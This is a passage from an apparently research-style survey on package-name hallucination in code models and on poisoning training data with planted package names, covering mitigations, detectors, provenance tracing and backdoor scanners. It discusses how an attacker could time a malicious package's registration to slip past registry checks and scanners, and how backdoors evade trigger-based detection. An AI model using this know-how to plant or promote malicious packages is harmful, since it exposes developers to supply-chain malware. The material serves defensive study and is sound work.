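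These starting rates are high because Spracklen and colleagues chose 20 requests that reliably led to hallucinations. The 40 test requests reworded those 20 tasks, so the results show that the improvement holds under new wording, but not that it extends to new tasks. This is a serious limitation for planted names, since training can suppress only the names the model outputs, and `no such parser` may never appear if nobody asks about reading dates.

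*Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides a better test of performance on new tasks. Its method, BOUND, first finds the five groups of weights that most affect how likely a model is to name real rather than nonexistent packages. It then trains a small add-on for each group, leaving the original weights unchanged. The training again encourages real names, discourages nonexistent ones and preserves other behaviour. The add-ons average 731 kilobytes, and training them takes about 83 seconds.

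The team edited each of three open models using 50 requests at a time, then tested it on 409 to 934 other requests. The table shows their averages alongside the results for the other two methods. Each percentage is the share of package names that don't exist.

| Method | What the test covered | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| PackMonitor | Automatically generated requests | 3.25–8.39% | 0% |
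| Adaptive unlearning, 7 billion parameters | Rewordings of the training tasks | 21.23% | 2.56% |
| Adaptive unlearning, 16 billion parameters | Rewordings of the training tasks | 27.75% | 6.13% |
| BOUND | Lists of recommended packages, new tasks | 44.2% | 15.3% |
| BOUND | Installation commands, new tasks | 33.4% | 22.0% |
| BOUND | Generated code, new tasks | 26.2% | 22.8% |

The methods can't be ranked because their starting rates differ too much. Within BOUND's own results, the benefit shrinks outside the kind of answer used for editing. It removed about two-thirds of the nonexistent names from package lists but only about an eighth from generated code, where an agent would be most likely to act on them.

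A low hallucination rate can also mean that a model has stopped recommending packages. When Liu and colleagues applied ROME, an older editing method, to Llama 3.1, the share of answers with a nonexistent package fell from 83% to 16%, but the share with at least one real package also fell, from 82% to 1%. With BOUND, models usually kept naming real packages.

None of these experiments used a planted name. Training might suppress a planted name as easily as one the model invented, but it might not if the model had learned the name from thousands of passages.

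### Other defences while a model is running

*Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses* compares seven ways to reduce hallucinations without changing a model or restricting it to a list of packages. It tests them on eight open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, each recommending packages for Python, JavaScript, Ruby and Rust.

One defence retrieved information about real packages from the registry and added it to the prompt. This reduced the hallucination rate in only 18 of the 32 combinations. In another, self-refinement, the model criticised and revised its own answer. The remaining five changed how the model chose each token. Greedy decoding, the simplest of these, always takes the most probable token. It gave the best average balance between avoiding nonexistent packages and recommending useful ones.

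Greedy decoding is unlikely to stop a successful poisoning attack. If a model has learned a planted name such as `no such parser` as its most probable answer, greedy decoding will produce it every time. Two of the other methods compare a model's later layers with its earlier ones to bring out facts learned in training. A planted name is also learned in training, so these methods might even favour it.

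The researchers also put made-up package names into the prompts, which resembles run-time steering. Hallucination rates rose by up to 45 percentage points, and for Ruby they reached 80.9 to 95.2%. Retrieval and self-refinement then worked better than any method that only changed how the model chose tokens. The best defence therefore depends on whether the wrong name comes from the prompt or from the model's weights.

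### When the registry vouches for the attacker

Every method that checks names against a registry is vulnerable to an attacker who registers the made-up name. PackMonitor would then allow the name as soon as someone updated its list. An older list would still block it, but would also block every legitimate package released after the list was made.

Adaptive unlearning could do more harm. Once the attacker's package exists, training would stop discouraging its name and instead teach the model to recommend it. Spracklen and colleagues warn about this oracle poisoning. The process cannot distinguish a malicious registration from an honest one, so they say that developers must use a copy of the registry that has been audited for malicious packages.

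In Churilov's survey, only about 1% of the names invented by models were registered within six months. The rate would probably be higher for planted names, because an attacker who plants a name presumably means to register it.

Well-meant registrations also make these checks less reliable. For example, `react-codeshift` now passes a simple lookup because Eriksen registered it. A model trained to favour registered names could learn to recommend it. The package is harmless, but it doesn't do what the user wanted.

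The time of registration determines which checks can catch a planted name.

| When the attacker registers the name | Snapshot from the time of the crawl | Live lookup when a user gets the answer | Time for others to find the package first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the crawl | Name exists | Name exists | Probably months |
| Between the crawl and the model's release | Name is missing | Name exists | Weeks or months |
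| After the model starts to recommend it | Name is missing | Name is missing until registration | Little |

If the attacker registers the name early, it passes both lookups, but the package is public long before the model can lead anyone to install it. Security companies scan new packages, and the registry may remove this one before the model's release. Registering late avoids this exposure, but the name is then missing from the registry when the developer screens the training data. The delay also gives a researcher or a rival time to register the name first.

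How much the exposure hurts an attacker depends on how quickly scanners find malware. Churilov's data don't measure that speed, but they show that registries catch some malware, including the malicious packages once published under at least 23 of the suggested names.

A scan also covers only one version of a package. When Churilov inspected the one registered package from his published list, he found a single version containing a description file and no code. Someone may have reserved the name innocently, but a later version could contain malicious code. Scanners therefore have to check every new version, even if earlier ones were clean.

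### Checks that don't depend on existence

The simplest further check is a package's age, which helped the Softjourn engineer avoid a malicious package. In training data, a developer can compare a package's age with the number of sites that recommend it. If dozens of unrelated sites recommended a package that appeared last week, that would be suspicious even though the package exists.

BOUND in effect checks a package's age, although Liu and colleagues don't describe it that way. They count a package as real only if it had a release before the model's knowledge cutoff, the date when its training data ends. A name that an attacker registers after that date would still count as nonexistent, and BOUND's editing would discourage the model from recommending it. This loses little, because the model can't have learned about legitimate packages released after its cutoff. A name that the attacker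 registered earlier would still pass.

The publisher's history adds some information beyond the package's name. An account with years of work on widely used packages is a better sign than one created the same day as the package. But honest developers also start with no record, and attackers can build one, as those behind PromptMink did with their harmless packages. Download counts are weaker evidence still, because automated downloads inflate them.

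A company can also set a waiting period, such as a month, before it allows a newly published package. This gives scanners and other users time to find problems. It works best against late registration, because the people who received the model's first recommendations couldn't yet install the package. If an attacker registered the package before the crawl, the waiting period would end long before the model's release. The rule also delays useful new packages, and if it covered new versions of existing packages, it would need an exception for urgent security fixes.

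An allowlist, which permits only packages that someone has approved, avoids oracle poisoning because registering a name doesn't add it to the list. PackMonitor accepts custom lists, so a company could restrict a model to its approved packages, including private ones that aren't on PyPI. But if a programmer requests a package because a model suggested it, and the reviewer checks only that it exists, the planted name still gets onto the list.

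Registries can protect all their users by blocking outsiders from registering certain names. PyPI keeps a list of prohibited names, and npm can replace a malicious package with a harmless placeholder. Npm also reserves names that begin with an organisation's prefix for that organisation. A screen has to treat placeholders as a separate category, since a plain lookup would find them and count them as existing packages.

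A registry can't reserve a planted name until somebody finds it. A model developer that screens its training data might find it first, and could report it months before any model recommends it. But when Churilov had names to report to npm, npm's security mailbox no longer accepted outside reports, and its support site directed him to a bug bounty programme that didn't suit academic research.

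## Tests for telling a planted name from an invented one

A registry lookup shows whether a package exists, but not why a model recommended it. If nobody has registered the name, the lookup fails the same way whether the name was planted or invented. Current detectors of hallucinated packages check whether a package exists and, if it does, whether it looks suspicious. To find out why a model produced a name, an investigator needs evidence about the text the model learned from and how that text got onto the web.

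### What current detectors measure

Raj and Sahu built a detector for coding models that run on the user's own machine. It extracts package names from the model's code and looks them up on PyPI. It flags a name that isn't on PyPI, unless a list of 24 common import names links it to a real package. If the package exists, a random forest of 400 decision trees votes on whether it looks genuine. The trees use ten features. Eight describe the name, including its length and similarity to popular packages. The other two are the number of maintainers and whether the PyPI record links to GitHub.

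Those last two features account for 82% of the weight in the trees' decisions. A one-line rule that accepts any package with a listed maintainer or a GitHub link did just as well, with an average F1 score of 0.99 against the trees' 0.98. (F1 combines the share of flags that are right with the share of bad names caught, and 1 is perfect.) These scores are uncertain because each model's test set contained only 2 to 12 hallucinated names, and for two of the seven models the 95% confidence interval runs from 0 to 1.

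In 385 runs with live models, the detector raised 179 flags, 90 of them for packages that exist on PyPI. Raj and Sahu describe these packages as squats and low-quality lookalikes but didn't check them all. One name, which programmers use to import the image library Pillow, accounts for 36 of the 90. Many of these flags therefore probably reflect confusion between import names and package names rather than attacks.

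Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui (2026), in *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code*, describe a detector that gives a probability instead of a yes or no. Each of its rules starts with an estimate of how often a flag is right, expressed as imaginary past results. For a name missing from PyPI, the rule starts as if 98 of 100 earlier flags had been right. For a package registered in the past 180 days with no author listed, it starts as if 3 of 10 had been right. If a rule starts with $\alpha$ right and $\beta$ wrong flags, and people later confirm $s$ flags and reject $f$, the new estimate is

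$$\frac{\alpha + s}{\alpha + \beta + s + f}$$

One rejected flag would lower the second rule's estimate from 0.30 to 3/11, or about 0.27. The researchers chose that rule's starting numbers by engineering judgement, so the 0.30 isn't a measured rate.

They tested the detector on 1,734 Python programs from six models, 244 of which imported a nonexistent package. With registry lookups alone, 95.6% of its flags were right, and it caught 88.1% of the hallucinations. Adding the rules about package records lowered the share of correct flags to 91.5% and did not change the share of hallucinations caught. However, a registry lookup also determined which flags counted as right, so these figures mostly measure how well one lookup agrees with another.

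The rules about package records added ten flags, all of them errors because the packages exist. The flags came from two recently registered packages that the test prompts had asked for by name. When a requested package doesn't exist, *Importing Phantoms* calls the result induced hallucination, as opposed to natural hallucination, where the model supplies the name itself. Only a name the model supplied can be evidence about its training. In Hillah and colleagues' test, none of the 1,134 programs for ordinary benchmark tasks imported a nonexistent package, so all 244 came from the 600 programs for prompts about niche or made-up libraries.

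Both detectors would flag an unregistered name and might miss it after someone registers it, whether the name was planted or invented. A better detector of this kind would protect users from more bad packages but still wouldn't show where the names came from.

### Possible signs of planting

An investigator could start by checking whether the name was on the web before any model produced it. If it was, a model could have learned it there. If the earliest known page appeared after a model first produced the name, the page's author may have copied it from a model.

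Nonexistent package names often appear in training data for harmless reasons. In *HALoGEN*, Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025) searched pretraining data for package names that models had hallucinated. Of the 73 nonexistent packages that the open model OLMo named, 28 (38%) appeared in its training data. For seven other models, whose training data wasn't public, the researchers searched open web datasets and found 42 to 72% of the names.

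They then read matching documents for five names per model. Some names belonged to files that other files in the same project imported. Others were outdated packages, import names of real packages, classes or functions inside another package, or parts of programs in other languages. The percentages probably also overstate how much the models learned from these documents, because the lists include common programming words and placeholders such as "your module", which occur in any large collection of code.

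A name's presence in training data is only weak evidence that someone planted it, so the 45 names that did not appear in OLMo's training data are more informative. Their absence is strong evidence that nobody planted them, although a few may still have come from training text, because the search covered only pretraining data and could have missed different spellings.

A sudden burst of pages recommending the same nonexistent package is more suspicious, but copying can also cause one, as with the 237 repositories that mentioned `react-codeshift`. Dozens of differently worded recommendations from new accounts on unrelated sites would be hard to explain by copying. Companies advertise real products this way, but nobody has a commercial reason to advertise a package that doesn't exist. The pages' dates are often uncertain, because a crawl shows only that a page existed by a certain day.

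A name's lack of resemblance to any real package is weak evidence that it was planted. Almost half of the invented Python names in the 2024 survey were at least six edits from the closest real package, so invented names are often unlike real ones. An attacker could also choose a name that resembles a real one.

If a new model recommends a package that its predecessor never mentioned, the cause may be planted text in the new training data, or it may be that the two models invent different names. Models differ a great deal in what they invent, even when they come from the same company. Churilov found an overlap score of 0.176 between the nonexistent names from Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. If the two lists were the same length, about 70% of the names on each would be missing from the other.

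Some of that difference is luck, because Churilov collected one answer per prompt. If the older model gives a name in 5% of its answers to a certain question, an investigator who asks once will usually miss it. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once takes 59 answers:

$$1 - 0.95^{59} \approx 0.95$$

A name that appears only for one narrow topic fits planting and invention equally well. An attacker would probably write about a single task, but most packages have a single purpose, and a model invents a name to suit the request. The model's description of the package might be more revealing. A model trained on many planted passages might describe the package's features the same way in separate conversations, while its description of an invented package might change each time. Nobody has tested this, and a descriptive name could lead a model to similar details without any planted text.

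Agreement between models also proves little, since five models share 104 names. Models from the same family agree especially often. When a small Llama model kept suggesting packages that Raj and Sahu's detector flagged, the software passed the request to a larger Llama model. The larger model also failed in 71 of 85 cases, often with the same names. Nor does a planted name have to appear in several models, because the poisoned text could reach one company's training set and miss another's.

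### One planted name among hundreds

Even a much better test would produce mostly false alarms if planted names are rare. Claude Haiku 4.5 produced 605 distinct nonexistent names in Churilov's survey. Suppose, purely for illustration, that someone planted one of them and the model invented the other 604, and that a test recognises a planted name 90% of the time and wrongly flags an invented one 5% of the time. On average, the test would wrongly flag about 30 invented names, and it could correctly flag at most one. No such test exists, and there is no evidence that anyone planted any of the 605 names.

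The test would flag about 30 invented names ($0.05 \times 604$), so the chance that a flagged name is the planted one would be

$$\frac{0.9}{0.9 + 30.2} \approx 0.03$$

or 3%. For a flag to be right half the time, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.15%.

The test would still be useful, because an investigator could trace about 30 names much more easily than 605. Combining it with other tests would also help. A flag from this test multiplies the odds that a name is planted by $0.9 / 0.05 = 18$. The odds start at 1 to 604, so flags from two such tests would raise the probability to about 35%, and flags from three would raise it to about 91%.

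This calculation assumes that the tests' errors are independent, but for many signs of planting they aren't. For example, one innocent mistake in a popular tutorial could produce three signs of planting: the name would appear in training data, it would spread across many pages within weeks, and several models would learn it.

Researchers also can't check the 90% figure on real cases, because nobody has a confirmed planted package name. They could create test cases by training an open model on a few harmless planted names, then check whether a test separates these from the names the model invents. The results might not apply to a commercial model, but they would give the first measured error rates.

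### Tracing a name to its source

The most direct way to trace a name is to search for it in the training data. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a public tool that searches the full training data of certain OLMo models. The largest model's data contains 3.2 billion documents, with 4.6 trillion tokens in total. The tool takes about 4.5 seconds to trace a model's answer of average length.

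The tool is fast because the researchers sorted the data in advance. Their index lists every position in the training data in alphabetical order of the text that follows it, so a program can find a phrase much the way a person looks up a word in a dictionary. For each point in a model's answer, the tool finds the longest passage starting there that appears word for word in the data. It keeps the rarest passages, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer, and retrieves up to ten documents for each.

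An investigator can search the training data for a suspicious name with infini-gram, the search engine that OLMoTrace uses, and count every occurrence. OLMoTrace itself might drop a short package name in favour of longer passages. It also merges overlapping passages, and *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) points out that the merged text may never occur as a whole in the data. A highlighted recommendation to install a package might therefore combine pieces of unrelated documents.

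Exact search works less well for longer code snippets. In *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026), OLMoTrace did well on 7-token snippets but poorly on those longer than 15 tokens, because every renamed variable breaks the match. This is a smaller problem for package names, which are short and only useful to an attacker if they are exact.

Finding the name in the training data doesn't prove that the model learned it there. Liu and colleagues warn against treating the documents their tool retrieves as causes of the answer. A language model gave the first document shown an average relevance rating of only 1.82 on a scale from 0 to 3.

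Influence functions try to estimate the cause. They use gradients, which show how each training example pushes the model's weights, to predict how an answer would change if one example counted for more in training. In the classical version, the influence of a page $z$ on an answer $a$ is

$$I(z, a) = -\nabla L(a)^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla L(z)$$

Here $L$ is the loss, $\nabla L$ is its gradient, and $H$ is a matrix that describes how the loss curves as the weights change. The loss is lower when the model gives a text a higher probability, so a negative result means that the page made the answer more likely. For a model with 7 billion parameters, $H$ has 7 billion rows and columns, so researchers have to approximate it. According to Liu and colleagues, influence functions take too much computation for datasets of trillions of tokens. It might be more practical to search for the name first and estimate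 the influence of only the pages that contain it.

The most convincing test would be to train the model again without the suspect pages and compare how often each version produces the name:

$$\Delta = P(\text{name} \mid \text{trained with the pages}) - P(\text{name} \mid \text{trained without them})$$

Two training runs can also differ by chance, so the developer would need to train a third version for comparison, with the same number of unrelated pages removed. Few companies would repeat a full training run to investigate one package name. They could resume from a copy saved before the original model saw the pages, or use a smaller model, though a small model might fail to learn a name that a large one picks up. Ravichander and colleagues leave causal tests of this kind to future work.

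| Method | Who can use it | What a positive result would show |
|---|---|---|
| Searching the full training data | The developer, or anyone if the data is public | The model could have learned the name from text |
| Estimating influence | Someone with the data, the weights and a lot of computing power | Particular pages probably made the name more likely |
| Retraining without the suspect pages | Usually only the developer, except for small open models | The pages caused the model to produce the name more often |
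| Searching a similar public dataset | Anyone | The name was on the web by the time of the crawl |

None of these methods can show why someone wrote the text.

### Investigating a closed model from outside

Someone without access to a commercial model's training data or weights can still rule out run-time steering by turning off search and added instructions. If the name still appears, it could be planted or invented.

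Dates can rule out planting if the first text containing the name appeared after the model's training data cutoff. The package's registration date is a poor substitute, because an attacker could publish the text months before registering the package.

The outsider can also ask older models the same questions, while the company keeps them available, and search public web datasets for the name. Finding it in one shows only that the company could have collected it too. Its absence is weaker evidence that the model invented the name than it would be for OLMo, because the company may have trained on pages that the public dataset lacks.

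A company could settle much of the question without publishing its training data. It could search the data for the name and report how many documents contain the name and when the company collected them. OLMoTrace's core software is open source, and Liu and colleagues say it works for any model whose provider has the full training data.

### What backdoor scanners look for

Backdoor scanners examine a finished model, so they usually don't need its training data. However, most are designed to find a trigger. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a small model that usually answers questions about capital cities correctly, but almost always agrees with a user's wrong suggestion if a fixed phrase comes first.

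An untriggered bias doesn't depend on a special phrase in the prompt, so a scanner can't compare the model's responses with and without one. Fendley and colleagues say such an attack has an "identity trigger", meaning that the attacker leaves the user's input unchanged. If a model has learned to recommend `no such parser`, any ordinary request for help with dates could lead it to suggest that package.

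Microsoft's Trigger in the Haystack, a recent scanner, has the model generate text without a prompt, since it may repeat poisoned text it has memorised. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that, in a test of models with up to 14 billion parameters, the scanner flagged 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and none of 13 clean ones.

This approach doesn't depend entirely on a secret phrase, since a model might also repeat a memorised package recommendation. But the relevant text may rarely appear. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model with a backdoor connected to Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts it wrote without a prompt related to the backdoor. A few hundred random texts from a code model might include none about dates, and a package name in one of them would look like any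 other.

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested scanning methods on about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. It assumed the defender has the model's weights and knows what kind of bad behaviour to look for, but has no training data and no clean version for comparison. Three methods that gradually adjust a piece of text until the model misbehaves never found the real trigger, and instead found other strings that broke the model's safety training.

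The researchers did better with a simple lookup. They tried about 24,000 random tokens, along with the real trigger, and measured how often each caused the bad behaviour. This identified the real trigger wherever the backdoor worked, but only because they had put it on the list. A defender could search for a planted package the same way, by giving the model thousands of programming tasks and recording which packages it recommends, as package surveys already do. A survey could find a planted name, but it would be mixed in with hundreds of invented ones.

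Some of the ToxScreen models have no trigger word and respond negatively whenever a prompt is about a certain famous person. Of the tested backdoors, these are the most similar to a package recommendation that appears for one topic. In both cases, the defender has to try the right topic to notice the behavior.

*LLM Forensics* (2026) looked for backdoors in the internal activity of models that had learned to switch languages, and separated prompts with a trigger from other prompts almost perfectly. But the researchers could label their examples because they knew the triggers in advance, whereas an investigator with a list of nonexistent package names doesn't know which, if any, were planted.

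Planted and ordinary behaviour may also use the same parts of a model. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, studied models that had learned language-switching triggers during pretraining. They ranked attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens, once by their role in processing the trigger and once by their role in choosing the output language normally. The two top-ten lists shared between three and six heads, judging by overlap scores of 0.18 to 0.43. Lasnier and colleagues hope defenders can exploit this overlap, but if a planted package recommendation used the same components as recommendations of real packages, it might be hard to recognise by examining the model's internals.

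Audits for hidden preferences are closer to this problem because they don't require a trigger. In *Distill to Detect* (2026), an auditing model questions a model that has a preference planted by fine-tuning, and must name that preference exactly. If the preference is for owls, answering "animals" counts as a failure. The same strictness would suit package names, since finding a preference for an obscure date library wouldn't identify the package. But the instructions tell the auditor that a planted preference exists, which someone investigating a commercial model wouldn't know.

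An automated method in *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) correctly identified 34 of 40 secret biases in loan decisions. The researchers put these biases in the models' prompts, so this success rate may not apply to preferences learned in training.

More general bias detectors are unlikely to help. *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (2025) tested three, which measure toxic language, attitudes to social groups and hurtful sentence completions, and found that they could miss planted biases. A polite package recommendation contains none of these. The paper also notes that a defender can't know in advance which bias an attacker will choose. With packages, the defender at least knows to look for a package name and can check whether it is in the registry, though this stops working once someone registers the name.

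### Wrong names that nobody planted on purpose

A model can also learn a nonexistent package name by accident, from a careless tutorial or from unchecked instructions that another model wrote. Such a name still counts as invented because nobody planted it, even though the model didn't make it up. Ravichander and colleagues use "Type B" for errors that come from wrong or out-of-context training text. Their other two types cover errors where the correct fact was in the data and errors where the data contained neither the correct nor the incorrect fact.

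No test of the model alone could reliably tell a planted name from one that an honest author wrote by mistake. The same sentences on the same pages would produce the same model, whoever wrote them. Retraining without those pages would make the model produce the wrong name less often in either case. Only evidence about who wrote the text can show that someone meant to teach a model the name.

For text written by a model, the order of events can help show whether a name was planted or invented. If an earlier model suggested the name before the first page containing it appeared, the page's author may have just published that suggestion. This isn't conclusive, because an attacker could also take a name from a model and promote it, or the earlier model could have learned the name from a page that no longer exists.

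Developers can screen out the name, and registries can block it, without knowing who wrote the text it came from. The source matters more for the follow-up. Correcting the text may be enough if it was an honest tutorial, but an attacker may have planted other names, so investigators should then check what else the same accounts posted.

The best evidence of planting would connect the text to the package, such as proof that one person recommended the name on many sites under different accounts and later registered it with malware. Registration by someone with no known connection to the text would not be enough, because attackers also look for names already spread by honest mistakes. Website owners and registries hold most of the relevant account records, so model developers and outside researchers usually could not prove the connection without their help.
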